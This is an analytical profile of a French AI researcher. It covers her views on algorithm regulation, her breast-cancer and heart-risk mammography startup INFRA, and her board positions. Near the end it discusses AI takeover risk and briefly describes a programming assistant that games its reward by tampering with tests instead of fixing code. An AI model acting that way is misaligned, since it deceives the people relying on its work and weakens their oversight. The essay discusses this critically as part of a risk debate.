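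Jean co-wrote *Who Should Decide How Algorithms Decide?* (Esposito, Tse and colleagues, 2019), which describes a Chinese-made and an American-made self-driving car about to collide. The two systems may follow different ethical preferences, and the Chinese one may be able to use social-scoring data that American carmakers don't have. Jean and her co-authors ask whether one system should be able to overrule the other if its richer data could produce better decisions, and whether cities, national governments or international bodies should be responsible. *Whose Information?*, from April 2020, dealt with control over data and called for a new concept of "digital agency". Project Syndicate's *Josh Entsminger* page lists it among the articles by Entsminger, who also co-wrote the piece on cars. In Jean's third article for the site, from September 2020, she and Bertrand Badré warned that the pandemic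 crisis would deepen unless the public regained trust in science and financial institutions.

By 2021 Jean had given up on self-regulation. In an interview for the magazine *La Vie*, she told Félicité de Maupeou (2021) that people had once expected ethical companies to win customers, which would push others to follow. This hadn't happened, she thought, because the industry consists of a few very large companies for which an ethical stand is too great a commercial risk. Individual conscience also has limits. Jean said she had received no training in ethics until she was 27. In her brain injury research she refused data from an Asian group because she knew it tested on animals without an ethical framework, and she also refuses to work on autonomous weapons. But she wants rules that don't depend on such refusals, including compulsory testing before release, as for medicines. She cited Facebook,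 whose software had just asked viewers of a video of Black men whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates".

The comparison with medicines fits poorly with her central claim. Regulators approve drugs without fully understanding how they work, based on trials that measure their effects on patients. If the same approach suits algorithms, regulators can approve or refuse a particular one without evaluating it completely. In practice, her position may be close to ordinary product regulation, with an emphasis on procedure.

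She also wants to require companies to use explainability methods, which recover at least part of an algorithm's logic. These methods can be applied to the data before training, during training or to the finished program. She told de Maupeou that training sets a learned algorithm's logic implicitly and that this logic can't be fully explained, but that it would be a pity to give up an algorithm that detects brain tumours. This is more careful than the claim in her first book that an algorithm only does what someone programmed it to do, because people choose a learned algorithm's data and goal but don't write the resulting rule.

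In the heart attack example, an explanation of the finished program might show that it relied on chest pain, which a doctor would probably find reassuring. Someone would find the missing diagnoses only by checking the records against an independent source, so the law would have to require a test and specify what a company must test against.

De Maupeou asked whether algorithms should be banned altogether from some areas, such as justice. Jean warned against bans on principle and preferred to distinguish between uses. She said facial recognition risks mass surveillance in the street but is harmless when it matches a traveller to a biometric passport. She liked the idea behind DataJust, a French government programme for estimating compensation for bodily injury, because it could reduce differences between regions and would leave the final decision to a judge. She called it dangerous to predict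 where crimes will happen or who will commit them, because such predictions are prone to bias and a judge has no practical way to confirm or reject them.

That last reason is close to Numerico's worry about opaque systems, but it also counts against DataJust. A judge who sees a suggested sum can't easily check how the program calculated it either, and may find it easier to accept the figure than to justify a different one. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also distinguishes between uses, but bans some outright. It prohibits predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, and tightly restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but doesn't restrict passport checks.

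When asked whether the problem was more political than individual, Jean didn't really answer. She said that people who understand algorithms can see their real value and their risks, and that most large technology companies don't explain their tools well enough. She came closer to an answer in 2026, when she told BNP Paribas Personal Finance, in a discussion of the environmental impact of digital tools, that individual effort has no real global effect unless states act. In another interview, The Agility Effect's *Algorithms are neither good nor bad, they're what we make them*, she had put the responsibility on people in general, noting that there is a human being behind every algorithm.

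She also rejected de Maupeou's suggestion of slowing innovation to give governments time to catch up. A slowdown would deprive people of its benefits, she said, while compulsory tests would save companies the time they spend repairing errors after a scandal. But she conceded that research was moving into industry faster and that the gap between technology and the law was widening.

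## INFRA, company boards and public positions on AI, 2020 to 2026

Jean returned to medical research in 2020, when she and a collaborator began an independent project on breast cancer. She told BNP Paribas Personal Finance that they were looking for faint signs of the disease on mammograms that show no visible tumour. The project became INFRA, which she now chairs.

L'Oréal's *2024 universal registration document*, the annual filing that presented Jean to shareholders, dates the founding of INFRA to 2023. TheOrg dates her role there to April 2024. The filing deserves more weight because a listed company is responsible for what it files, although L'Oréal presumably got the date from Jean. Her title changed from co-CEO and chief AI officer in that filing to chairwoman and chief AI officer in L'Oréal's *2025 Universal Registration Document*.

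Some profiles of Jean name another company, DPEEX, which may be an earlier form of INFRA, though that is a guess. An earlier form could have existed between 2020 and 2023, and Saïd Business School's biography mentions a company that she co-founded in 2021. But Jean didn't mention DPEEX when she described INFRA's origins, and it doesn't appear in either L'Oréal filing. The 2025 filing lists only one company office that she gave up in the previous five years, at Navya, a maker of driverless shuttles. This is consistent with DPEEX having become INFRA, but also with Jean never having held a formal office at DPEEX.

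### Looking for a cancer that nobody can see yet

On a mammogram, a radiologist looks for changes such as a lump, a distorted patch of tissue or a cluster of tiny calcium deposits. Jean says that a cancer usually develops for two to five years before a tumour shows up. INFRA's first product is based on the idea that the cancer alters the image during those years, too faintly for a radiologist to notice but enough for a program to detect.

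According to Jean, doctors already use AI in radiology to spot very small tumours and to measure how much dense tissue a breast contains and where it lies, which is linked to the average risk of cancer. A radiologist can check these findings by looking at the image, but the evidence for an invisible sign has to come from what happens to the patient later.

In the interview Jean described training only in general terms, as an optimisation calculation, and said nothing specific about INFRA's own model. A program of this kind would need old mammograms that radiologists had read as normal, from women whose later health is known. The developers label each image 1 if the woman developed breast cancer within, say, five years, and 0 if she didn't. The program converts the image into a probability p, and a formula penalises it for being wrong:

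- If she developed cancer: penalty = −ln p
- If she did not: penalty = −ln(1 − p)

If a woman later had cancer, the penalty is 4.6 for a predicted probability of 1% and 1.6 for 20%. The computer adjusts the parameters, often millions of them, until the average penalty stops falling on images set aside for checking. Unlike Jean's simulations of rubber, a program like this uses no physical equations, so it depends entirely on the examples.

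Useful examples are scarce. If 6 women in 1,000 develop breast cancer within the chosen period (an illustrative figure), collecting 1,000 cases requires the records of about 167,000 women. Jean says INFRA develops models that need less data and less energy. She doesn't explain how, and a faint signal normally takes more examples to detect than a strong one.

### What would test the claim

Even if the program does well on old images, it might not be detecting invisible cancers. Radiologists sometimes miss a visible tumour, and a program trained on "normal" mammograms could simply learn to catch those mistakes. That would be useful, but it isn't what INFRA is promising. To rule out this possibility, experienced radiologists would have to review the images, knowing which women fell ill, and remove every case with a visible tumour.

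The program could also be estimating risk without detecting any trace of disease. Older women and women with dense breasts develop more cancers, and a mammogram contains information about both age and density. One way to tell is to check whether the program picks out the breast where the tumour later appears. Age raises the risk equally in both breasts, but an early cancer should leave signs in that one.

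The next step would be to fix the program and run it on mammograms from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. False alarms matter a great deal because most women with a normal mammogram are healthy. If 60 out of 10,000 such women will develop cancer, a program that flags 70% of those 60 and wrongly flags 10% of the others gives 42 correct warnings and 994 false ones. Only 4% of the women it flags will develop the disease. Doctors couldn't do a biopsy, because there would be no lump to sample. They could offer an MRI scan or more frequent screening, but these cost money and cause worry.

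Even accurate warnings might not save lives. If a woman would die of her cancer at 65, finding it at 57 instead of 60 raises her survival after diagnosis from five years to eight, but she still dies at 65. Treatment also harms some women whose early cancers would never have hurt them. The decisive study would therefore randomly assign women to screening with or without the program's warnings, then count advanced cancers and deaths in both groups. It would take many years, and would also test what Jean calls her ultimate dream of catching breast cancer so early that it becomes a simple chronic disease.

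In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (2026), Gommers and colleagues report a randomised Swedish trial of two ways to read mammograms from about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each image. In the other group, a program scored the images to decide whether one or two radiologists should read them, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. The cancers counted include those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round. These were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

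The Swedish result is not evidence for or against INFRA's claim, because the trial tested a different program on a different task. That program helped radiologists find cancers that further tests could confirm straight away. Women whose mammograms looked normal got no follow-up based on a forecast of later cancer. About a fifth of the cancers in the AI group still came to light between screenings, and an early warning might help in such cases. Some of these cancers grow so fast that there may have been nothing to find at the previous screening.

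### Heart risk from the same image

INFRA's second product would estimate a woman's risk of heart disease from the same mammogram. It seems to be a later addition. In undated biographies, Bologna Business School and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs mention only the early detection of breast cancer, as L'Oréal did in its 2024 document. Jean says the company widened its aims because women's health needs a "holistic" approach, and that it chose the two most prevalent diseases in women, breast cancer and heart attack. (Plenty of conditions are more common than either, but breast cancer is the most common cancer in women and heart disease is the leading cause of death.)

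The idea is plausible because some women have calcium deposits in the walls of their breast arteries, which show up white on a mammogram, and these women are more likely to have heart disease. Jean didn't say whether INFRA's model uses these deposits. The idea is also practical, since many women already go for mammograms and a second result would need no extra appointment or radiation.

The score would be useful only if it predicted heart attacks better than a doctor can from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Age is the difficult factor, because calcium deposits and heart attacks both become more common as women get older. A program could appear to predict heart attacks when it is mostly estimating age, which the clinic already knows. Researchers would have to compare women of the same age and follow them for perhaps ten years.

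The training records could also be missing women's unrecognised heart attacks, a gap Jean describes. Training only on women doesn't solve this, and the program would be worst at warning the patients whose symptoms doctors were already overlooking.

Jean cited no published paper, clinical trial or regulatory clearance for either product in the interview, and L'Oréal's filings mention none. INFRA doesn't appear to have announced a funding round either. Her wording suggests the work is still in development. She said the heart model "is going to be able" to assess risk, and that INFRA wants to make its products available everywhere "later". L'Oréal was less careful in its 2024 document, where it wrote in the present tense that INFRA finds early breast cancers with AI, which a shareholder could easily have taken to mean that INFRA had a working product.

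In the European Union, software that helps doctors diagnose disease counts as a medical device, and its maker must show that it is safe and performs as claimed before selling it. In 2021, Jean called for compulsory testing of algorithms before release, as for medicines. Her standard should clearly apply to INFRA's products, but the evidence she has given in public so far doesn't meet it.

Jean also says that patients' access to such tools depends on where they live, because not every French radiology centre has AI, and those that do may have it only for some kinds of image. She blames mainly the cost and wants France to rethink how its health insurance system pays for AI.

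### Company boards

Jean took her first seat on a listed company's board recorded in L'Oréal's filings in the same year as she began the breast cancer research. Navya (2020) announced on 2 November that she had joined its supervisory board as an independent member. In a French company with this structure, a management board runs the business and a supervisory board oversees it. Navya had sold nearly 160 of its driverless shuttles by the end of 2019, and was testing one at Châteauroux without a safety driver on board. Its chairman, Charles Beigbeder, cited her expertise in numerical modelling and algorithms. (The announcement also helps to date some of her other work, since it lists her as already advising Boston Consulting Group and working with Altermind and the education ministry.)

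Less than three years later, in February 2023, Navya went into receivership, and on 18 April the commercial court in Lyon ordered its liquidation, as Navya (2023) reported. Gaussin, a French industrial vehicle maker, bought most of the business for 1.4 million euros through a joint venture with the Japanese group Macnica, and kept 143 of the 206 employees in France. L'Oréal says Jean's term on the board ended in 2023 but doesn't give the month. These documents don't show what advice she gave or how much influence she had, so the company's failure is little evidence of how she performed as a director.

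L'Oréal's shareholders appointed Jean to the company's board for four years on 29 April 2025, along with the former JP Morgan banker Isabelle Seillier and Téthys, the holding company of the Bettencourt Meyers family, L'Oréal reports. The board sets the group's strategy and monitors how managers carry it out. Jean is one of nine independent directors among its 18 members, which means the company considers her free of ties that could compromise her judgement. She is also one of the few directors without a seat on any of the board's four specialised committees, according to L'Oréal's *Board Of Directors* page as of April 2026.

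When L'Oréal's board proposed her as a director, it said it wanted her expertise in digital technology, especially AI, and in research and innovation. It also mentioned her outlook as an entrepreneur, her knowledge of North American business and her support for diversity. The appointment is in tension with *Le code a changé*, in which she criticises the pressure to look perfect on Instagram, because L'Oréal promotes its cosmetics on social networks. A director with her views could be useful there, but board discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell whether she has raised the subject.

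She also sits on the supervisory board of Arte France, the French half of the Franco-German cultural channel Arte. A press report, *Le journaliste Giuliano DA EMPOLI et la juriste Arancha GONZALEZ* (2024), lists her among the members and describes their duties. The board has fifteen members and meets at least four times a year. It debates the main strategic and economic decisions before they take effect, appoints the executives and checks their management.

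L'Oréal's 2025 document lists several other posts. Jean is on the board of the Inria Foundation, which supports projects connected with Inria, France's national research institute for computing. She is also on the international advisory council of Edmond de Rothschild, a private banking and asset management group. Such councils normally have no power over a company's decisions. She is a director of the ENGIE Foundation and of La French Tech Los Angeles, and helps raise money for La Maison des Femmes, which cares for women who have suffered violence.

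### Forecasts, responsibility and the expected slowdown

In the interview, which BNP Paribas Personal Finance published as a podcast on 4 February 2026, Jean also discussed where AI is heading. She told listeners to distrust people with an "apocalyptic" long-term vision, who describe what will happen in 50 or 100 years and always imagine the worst. She said such predictions attract attention in the media and on social networks, and gave the idea that AI would exterminate humanity as an example of excessive extrapolation. She recommended listening to people who work in the field, speak with restraint and are willing to say "I don't know".

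Her main reason is that nobody knows which technologies will come out within a year, and their effects will depend on decisions by individuals, companies and states. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know what work will look like in 30 years. It is a weaker objection to warnings about risk, because uncertainty doesn't rule out a bad outcome. People insure their houses without knowing whether they will burn down. Jean also urges listeners to examine a speaker's motives. Those motives are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

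Some of the best-known warnings don't fit her description, because they come from people who have worked on the technology itself and who speak of a risk, not a certainty. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, considers an AI takeover a substantial risk. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern neural networks, fears that people could lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves.

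Christiano starts from the kind of optimisation that Jean described. Training adjusts a model to get high scores, and a high score isn't always the same as helping people. For example, a programming assistant rewarded when the tests pass can fix the program or tamper with the tests. Christiano worries that models could learn to game the grading. Tampering requires only a method that scores well, not understanding or emotion, so it could happen even if Jean is right, as she may well be, to stress that AI is purely statistical and that a program can recognise a sad face without understanding sadness.

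Models would have to go far beyond cheating on tests to take over, and people could intervene before then by improving the tests, restricting what the models can access or no longer using them. The disagreement is partly about whether people would notice in time and could still stop a system more capable than themselves. Jean's general remarks don't address either question.

Jean says that the people who design, own and use AI models share responsibility for them, since someone can misuse even a well-designed tool. This is sensible as a rule about blame, and it keeps companies from blaming their software. But people can be responsible for something they no longer control, as the owner of a dam is after it bursts. Hinton and Christiano fear that nobody will be able to stop an AI system, even if everyone knows who built it.

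Jean also said she wouldn't be surprised if AI innovation reached a plateau. Large models need a lot of energy and are expensive to train and run, and she expects these limits to slow progress for a time. She thinks the slowdown would then push researchers to find ways around the limits, such as algorithms that need less data, more efficient servers, and the use of light to carry information. She and Erwan Le Noan have expressed this idea in the maxim that norms extinguish creativity while constraints reveal it.

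Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to the amount of computing and data, give her prediction of a plateau some support. They show that each further gain takes a larger increase in both. But these formulas describe a given method, and a better algorithm can achieve the same result with less. Researchers have reason to look for better algorithms before any slowdown, because they save energy and money. Jean's own example suggests this, since she says people have been working for more than ten years on using light to carry information. She gave no date for the plateau and no measure for recognising one, so her prediction is hard to check.
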